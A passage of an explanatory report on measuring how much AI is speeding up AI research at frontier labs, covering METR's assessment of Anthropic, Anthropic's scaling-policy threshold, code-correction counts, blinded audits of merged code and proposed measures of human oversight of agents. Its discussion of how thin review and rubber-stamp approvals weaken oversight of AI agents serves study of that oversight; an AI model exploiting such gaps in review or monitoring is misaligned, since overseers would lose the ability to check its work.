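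By October 2026 the staff's estimates were much higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji reactions. On average, they said Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that research at an AI company has sped up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models,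 mostly for analysing data. The team saw records of unreleased models but didn't ask to try those models.

METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Most, but not all, of the team supported it.

The published part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

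The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the index did underrate the earlier models, some of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. That argument is hard to defend once the internal models are included. METR's separate tests of public models point in the same general direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

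News coverage made METR's estimate sound broader than it was. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate concerns tasks with clear goals and gradable results, and METR says it isn't certain how well progress on those tasks carries over to wider abilities.

Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence Anthropic redacted included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these could help other developers speed up. Publishing them might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

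METR disclosed two other details that affect how far readers can rely on its judgement. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

It isn't clear whether edit or correction rates played any part. METR's summary of the data it received, which Mowshowitz quotes, lists metrics on two stages of training, computing power, benchmark scores, analyses of AI speed-up, forecasts and interviews. Corrections aren't on that list, though they could have been part of the speed-up analyses or the redacted evidence.

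### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

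METR's interviews show how hard it is to separate the causes of the speed-up. One researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason.

Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half. Anthropic needs computing power for experiments as well as for training its main models, and researchers who can test more ideas need more computing power for experiments. The company therefore had a strong incentive to expand this computing power in step with its researchers' productivity. In Greenblatt's formula, if researchers' work and computing power for experiments grow by the same factor, the researchers account for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion.

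The objection is reasonable, but it depends on whether Anthropic really expanded its experiments that much, and partly on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, one could fairly credit AI with that part of the progress too.

Cotra assumes METR's result is correct and calculates how much faster researchers must be working. Doubling the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, the uplift must be the square of that, between 4 and 9. It must be higher still after months of rapid progress, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Cotra's very uncertain guess is roughly 10, close to the staff's estimate of 12. The match is only weak evidence for the calculation, which rests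 on many assumptions, because the staff's estimate comes from an emoji poll. If Tadepalli is right about computing power, the necessary uplift is much smaller.

None of this requires AI to do research by itself. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training models, though researchers saw "signs of life". At Anthropic, AI seems to speed up research mainly by helping people do it.

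### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling the risks of more capable models, includes a test for when AI has sped up research enough to need special attention. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, two conditions must hold. Anthropic must see or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The automation of AI research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs.

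In August, Anthropic said in its Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

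By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic has already met it. One reason for doubt is that METR compared recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be only a 1.67-fold increase under the policy.

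Neither condition includes how often people correct code. Anthropic could meet the threshold while its engineers corrected Claude as often as ever, as long as the corrections were quick. It could also miss the threshold with no corrections at all if a shortage of computing power delayed experiments.

### Whether the acceleration vindicates the correction count

If METR is right, people who took falling corrections as a sign that AI was speeding up research were correct, at least about Anthropic. But the decline was good evidence only if it would have been much less likely without the acceleration. Corrections can also fall for many other reasons, including lighter review, easier tasks and a switch from editing code to instructing the AI.

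Suppose corrections have a 95% chance of falling if AI is greatly speeding up research, and a 70% chance if it isn't. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should then raise their estimate of a great speed-up from 50% to about 58% after learning that corrections have fallen. The 70% is a guess, but it would have to be much lower to justify a large change in the estimate.

A better model could well be causing both trends, since it would make fewer coding mistakes and also help researchers in other ways. A falling count of corrections would then correctly suggest that research was speeding up, but it would still be a poor guide to how much. In the ten-hour example, a 75% fall in corrections made research between 14% and 36% faster, depending only on how long the corrections had taken.

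The timing doesn't fit especially well either. Anthropic reports that human interventions per session fell by almost 40% between August and December 2025. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI became the main cause only later. The effect may have been delayed, since better code in autumn could lead to better models the following spring. But with about a year of data from one company, it is hard to distinguish a delayed effect from two trends that happened to overlap.

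## Measures that would be more trustworthy

A falling correction count is hard to interpret because it depends on how closely people review the code. To address this, a company can have people reread a random sample of merged code under the same conditions each time, and test how many flaws they miss. This would reveal much more about AI-written code than the correction count does, but the company would need other measures to find out who is doing the rest of the research.

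### A blinded audit of merged code

Once a quarter, for example, the company draws a random sample of the changes merged since the last draw. It has to choose them after the merge, so that nobody who writes or approves a change knows whether it will be audited. An auditor who didn't work on the change then reads it as it was merged, along with the original request. Without the request, the auditor could tell that an export button produces a file, but not that the customer wanted last year's orders in it.

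The auditors need time set aside for auditing, when nobody expects other work from them. In Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation, people were very good at noticing failures when that was their only task. The company should also allow the same time per line in every audit. Otherwise, the auditors could find fewer errors because they were busier, even if the code was no better, and the correction count has the same fault.

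The auditors shouldn't know whether a person or an AI wrote the code, since some people are harder on AI-written code and others trust it too much. Removing names and co-author labels won't fully hide who wrote the code, because AI-written code is often wordier, so the company can ask the auditors to guess the author of each change and publish how often they were right. A blinded comparison could test Anthropic's judgement, quoted by The Decoder, that Claude's code was "somewhat worse" than its staff's in late 2025 and roughly on par by the middle of 2026. But Anthropic's engineers now write so little by hand that there may be few human changes to compare.

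Hiding the date of each change from the auditors also helps. Auditors may get stricter or more lenient over the years, so each round should include some changes from earlier rounds, reviewed by new auditors. If they flag 12% of a batch in which the original auditors flagged 8%, the standard has become stricter, and the company can adjust for that when it compares the two years.

An auditor who reports a flaw has to explain what would go wrong, and a second person has to reproduce it, ideally with a failing test. Complaints about style go on a separate list. The audit then counts only flaws, while the correction count also includes many edits people make because of taste or because they changed their minds.

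The company also needs to measure how many bugs the auditors miss. It can take 50 old changes that later turned out to contain a bug, restore them to their original state and shuffle them into the sample. Invented bugs tend to be too easy to find, so real ones make a better test, but they aren't a perfect sample either. The original reviewers missed them all, so they may be harder to spot than the average flaw. Somebody eventually noticed each of them, though, so they will include few of the errors that produce a wrong number without any visible failure. For research code, the company would have to plant some of those itself, such as a scoring script that drops unanswered questions.

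### From flaws found to flaws present

The estimate comes from one division:

*share of changes with a flaw ≈ share in which auditors find a flaw ÷ detection rate*

If the auditors find flaws in 6% of changes and catch 60% of the known defects, about 10% of all changes contain a flaw. Suppose that a year later they find flaws in only 4% of changes but catch only 40% of the known defects. The estimate is still 10%, so the auditors found fewer flaws because they got worse at catching them, not because the code improved.

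The estimate is rough. In a sample of 430 changes, 6% is about 26 flawed ones, and a 60% detection rate might come from finding 30 of 50 planted defects. With those numbers, sampling error alone means the true share of flawed changes could be anywhere from about 6.5% to 15.5%. Planting 200 defects instead of 50 would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from having found only 26 flaws.

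Somebody should reproduce each reported flaw before it counts, because even a low rate of false alarms can distort the results. If auditors wrongly flag just 2% of sound changes, nearly a third of their findings are mistakes, and the true share of flawed changes is about 7%.

The company should then follow the sampled code for a fixed period, such as 90 days. Suppose that 8 of the changes the auditors passed prove flawed in that time. The auditors then caught at most 26 of 34 flawed changes, or 76%. That fits a detection rate of 60%, since more flaws may surface later. If the auditors had caught 90% of the known defects, the 76% maximum would suggest that those defects were too easy to find.

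### How many changes to check

Suppose the company wants to know whether the share of changes containing a flaw has fallen from 10% to 5%. If auditors catch every flaw, it needs about 430 changes from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. If auditors catch only 60% of flaws, they will find flaws in 6% and then 3% of changes, and the company will need about 750 changes from each period. Detecting a smaller drop, from 10% to 8%, would take about 3,200 changes from each period even if auditors caught every flaw.

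If auditors catch every flaw, finding none in a sample of 300 changes is still compatible with a flaw rate of about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no flaws about one time in twenty. If they catch only 60% of flaws, the rate could be about 1.7%.

Random samples often miss rare but serious problems. If one change in a thousand could ruin a training run, a random sample of 300 changes will include none of these about three times in four. The company should therefore sample risky code more heavily. If 5% of changes touch the training software, a random sample of 430 would include about 21 of them. The company could instead draw 200 from the training software and 230 from everything else, then weight each group by its share of all changes when calculating the average.

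A more trustworthy measure should also separate results by kind of work and level of severity. OpenAI's agents, for example, do well at monitoring training runs but badly at writing the code that serves models, and averaging the two results would hide that difference. The categories should be based on something stable, such as the part of the codebase being changed, rather than on an AI's ratings of task difficulty, which change. But each category needs its own sample. At 430 changes per category, eight categories would require 3,440 changes, so most companies would have to settle for three or four categories.

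The basic audit doesn't take much staff time. At an hour each, 430 changes and 50 known defects take 480 hours, or roughly one full-time auditor per quarter, plus some time to reproduce the flaws. METR's assessment of Anthropic took more than twice as much staff time.

### Measures of who does the research

Even a good audit covers only the quality of the code. Chan and colleagues, most of whom did the work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose fourteen measures of AI R&D automation and its effects, and rate how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share. Five of these measures would help most here.

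| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Defects by level of oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Capital share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |

To measure defects by level of oversight, a company would take random samples of AI output and record what kind of human review each item had, how much AI helped with that review, and any defects found. For each defect, it would note how serious it was and whether it surfaced during review, before release or afterwards. The samples would include analyses of experiments and logs of how an AI monitored a training run as well as pull requests, because some of the worst research errors are in the analysis. Companies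 would have to track which parts of each output an AI produced, and Chan and colleagues expect this to take more effort than their other oversight measures.

The main weakness is that existing checks may catch human mistakes better than AI mistakes. Mixing in known defects, as in the blinded audit, would help if some of them came from AI-written code. Comparing defect rates across levels of oversight is also difficult. If carefully reviewed changes have defects 8% of the time and unreviewed ones 3%, the likely explanation is that people review the risky changes. To learn what review achieves, a company would have to assign some extra reviews at random.

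Software could track researchers' time by monitoring their screens and using AI to sort their activity into categories such as debugging, designing experiments, instructing an agent or reviewing its output. A large shift from doing research to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation. The same records would show how much time people spend on review, which most arguments about falling corrections leave out. Someone would have to build the software and persuade staff to accept it, and it couldn't record thinking done away from the screen or how hard a person is concentrating.

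The hours also need to be divided by the amount of work. If researchers go from spending 10% of their week on review to 20% while merging eight times as much code, each line gets a quarter of the review time it used to. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. They estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. A time log should record monitoring separately, because someone watching a dashboard is supervising the AI but isn't reading its code.

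The survey of high-stakes decisions bears most directly on whether people still run the research. Whenever a company launches a large training run, divides computing power between teams or decides to release a model, the people who sign off would report whether an AI proposed the options, whether it recommended the choice, and whether they adopted its recommendation more or less unchanged. They would also describe any oversight of the AI. Adding these questions to existing approval forms would limit the extra work, though the company must first decide which decisions count. The answers are subjective, and people may not want to admit that an AI made their decision. A high level of AI involvement also doesn't show that the decisions were good.

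The survey would still be better than counting how much text agents produce about planning. OpenAI found that such text is a minimal fraction of agents' output, but a recommendation to abandon a project may take only one sentence even when the project's code takes ten thousand lines.

A list of the actions AI may take without approval is easier to produce. Any company that uses agents must already decide whether they can change production code, start training runs or open sensitive data, so it mainly has to record those decisions and keep them current. If agents gained permission to launch large training runs, that would suggest a lot of automation and a greater need for oversight. But requiring a person's approval provides little oversight if the person always approves. The list also doesn't show how reliable the AI is, so a long one could reflect either justified trust or recklessness.

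The capital share is the percentage of R&D spending that goes on computing power. It should rise as AI takes over work that the company used to pay people to do, and accountants can calculate it from existing records. But it also rises for other reasons. If a company that spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else doubles its computing budget for a larger training run, its capital share rises from 80% to 89% without any change in who does the research. Separating the cost of running agents from the cost of training would make the figure far more useful.

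Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their measures describe automation that has already happened. They also point out that AI could take over nearly every task, and progress could still be limited by one thing people do, such as setting the direction. If AI then learned to do that too, progress might speed up dramatically while the measures barely changed. The survey of decisions would probably show this first.

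### What companies and governments have begun to report

Companies have started to publish measures like these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power. None of these three headline measurements is a rate of escaped defects.

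OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and a tenth of its researchers more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. OpenAI's September figures use the prices it charges customers, so they probably overstate what the agents cost the company. Spending is also an unsteady measure of work, because the same work costs half as much when the price of running a model halves. OpenAI also reported that agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Its November report covers where researchers spend their time and compares agent use with labour costs, which comes close to two of Chan and colleagues' proposals.

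Google has also published data on its internal use of AI, in the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with benchmark-based estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete 80% of the time. The task lengths estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal results and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Some of this gap may come from differences in how each source defines a task and a success, but it is still a good reason to want data from real work.

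Governments ask for less. Chan and colleagues cite two laws. A California law requires large AI developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used in training. A company could comply with both without measuring how much of its research is done by AI. OpenAI says companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

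### Reading the measures together

The table shows what a large fall in the correction count probably means, depending on how the audited rate of escaped flaws and the time people spend reviewing each change have changed. It assumes that the count includes only flaws, whether people fixed them by hand or by instructing the AI, and that the mix of tasks is the same.

| Escaped flaws per change | Review time per change is steady | Review time per change is shrinking |
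|---|---|---|
| Falling | Fewer flaws reach reviewers, and careful review confirms it | Fewer flaws reach reviewers, so people can afford to read less |
| Flat | Fewer flaws reach reviewers, but they miss a larger share, perhaps because the remaining flaws are subtler | Fewer flaws reach reviewers, but lighter review has used up the gain |
| Rising | Reviewers are missing more, through inattention or because the flaws are harder to see | People are correcting less mainly because they are reading less |

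A company can also audit some of the AI's first drafts to find out whether fewer flaws reach reviewers because the AI writes better code or because automated checks remove more of its mistakes.

The edit rate is still useful here because it covers the flaws that reviewers correct before the merge, which the audit misses. Suppose reviewers correct flaws in 50 of every 1,000 changes, and the audit estimates that another 100 still have a flaw after the merge. About 150 changes were flawed before review, and reviewers caught a third of them. A year later, reviewers correct 10 of every 1,000 changes, and the audit estimates that another 50 are still flawed after the merge. The number of flawed changes has fallen by 60%, from about 150 to about 60. That is a big improvement, but the number of corrections fell by 80%, and reviewers now catch only a sixth of the flawed changes.

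A sudden rise in the correction rate can also warn of a problem, because inattention can't easily make corrections rise. If a team's corrections double in the week it switches to a new model, something has probably gone wrong, unless the team also took on harder work. Inattention can make corrections fall, so a company could send its auditors first to the teams whose corrections fell fastest.

The time people spend on corrections is more useful for measuring productivity than the number of corrections. It also helps to report corrections alongside the task's outcome. OpenAI does this for tasks whose outcome its classifier could establish, and found that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An outsider can learn more from this figure than from a correction rate alone, because it covers only successful tasks of a stated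 length.

### What happens when someone rewards the measure

A measure tends to get worse once people's pay or reputation depends on it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Corrections are especially easy to manipulate because an engineer whose manager wants fewer of them can stop making them. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, and it would be wise not to reward them for making fewer corrections either.

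Teams can also manipulate defect rates. Suppose a team merges 100 changes, 10 of which contain a flaw. If it splits each change into three, the same 10 flaws are spread over 300 changes, and the rate drops from 10% to about 3%. Counting flaws per line prevents this but rewards wordy code. Publishing both rates makes either trick easier to spot. A team can also label a serious bug as minor or as a missing feature, so the company should write its definitions before the audit and let somebody outside the team apply them.

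Auditors who know that their managers want good news may read less carefully. Planting known defects protects against this, because careless auditors miss those too and the formula corrects for the lower catch rate. The protection fails if the auditors can recognise the planted defects. If 10% of changes have real defects and the auditors catch 90% of the planted defects but only 20% of the real ones, they will find real defects in 2% of changes, divide by 0.9 and report a rate of about 2% instead of 10%. Whoever plants the defects has to keep the list secret and use new defects each time.

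Whole companies can also have incentives to misreport their automation. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate it for fear of government intervention. A company looking for investors might prefer to overstate it.

### Who should do the audit

The company's own engineers understand its code best but have the most to lose from a bad result. Outsiders are more independent, but might need weeks to learn how a training system works before they could find a subtle bug in it. A sensible compromise is for an outside organisation to draw the sample, keep the list of known defects and calculate the results, while company engineers from unrelated teams read the code. The outsiders would then re-read a small part of the sample on the company's premises to check that the engineers aren't overlooking defects.

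This would also reduce the confidentiality problem, because the code would stay inside the company. Only a few percentages would be published, and they wouldn't help a competitor train a better model. Chan and colleagues rate defect data as moderately to highly sensitive because it could expose weak oversight and raise safety concerns. A company would understandably want to keep that private, but outsiders would want to know it for the same reason.

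Some of the other measures do reveal companies' strategies, especially the survey of high-stakes decisions. For these, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry-wide figures. Those figures would protect secrets but hide the worst performer. If three companies of equal size had defect rates of 2%, 3% and 16%, the public would see only the industry-wide rate of 7%.

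METR's work with Anthropic shows that the terms of access matter. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR wrote the summary without payment, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. The terms of the November assessment were better for readers. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the findings depended on the missing information. Even so, Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

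An audit could avoid much of this if the contract fixed in advance which figures the auditor would publish, whether or not they turned out to be flattering. Those figures should include the auditor's detection rate and the sample size, so that readers can redo the calculation. This matters because people can interpret the same figures differently, as METR and Anthropic did with those in Anthropic's August risk report.

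Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators are meant to monitor measures like the ones Anthropic has published, and they would also be well placed to audit merged code. Using several organisations helps because a lone auditor that depends on the company for access has a reason not to upset it.
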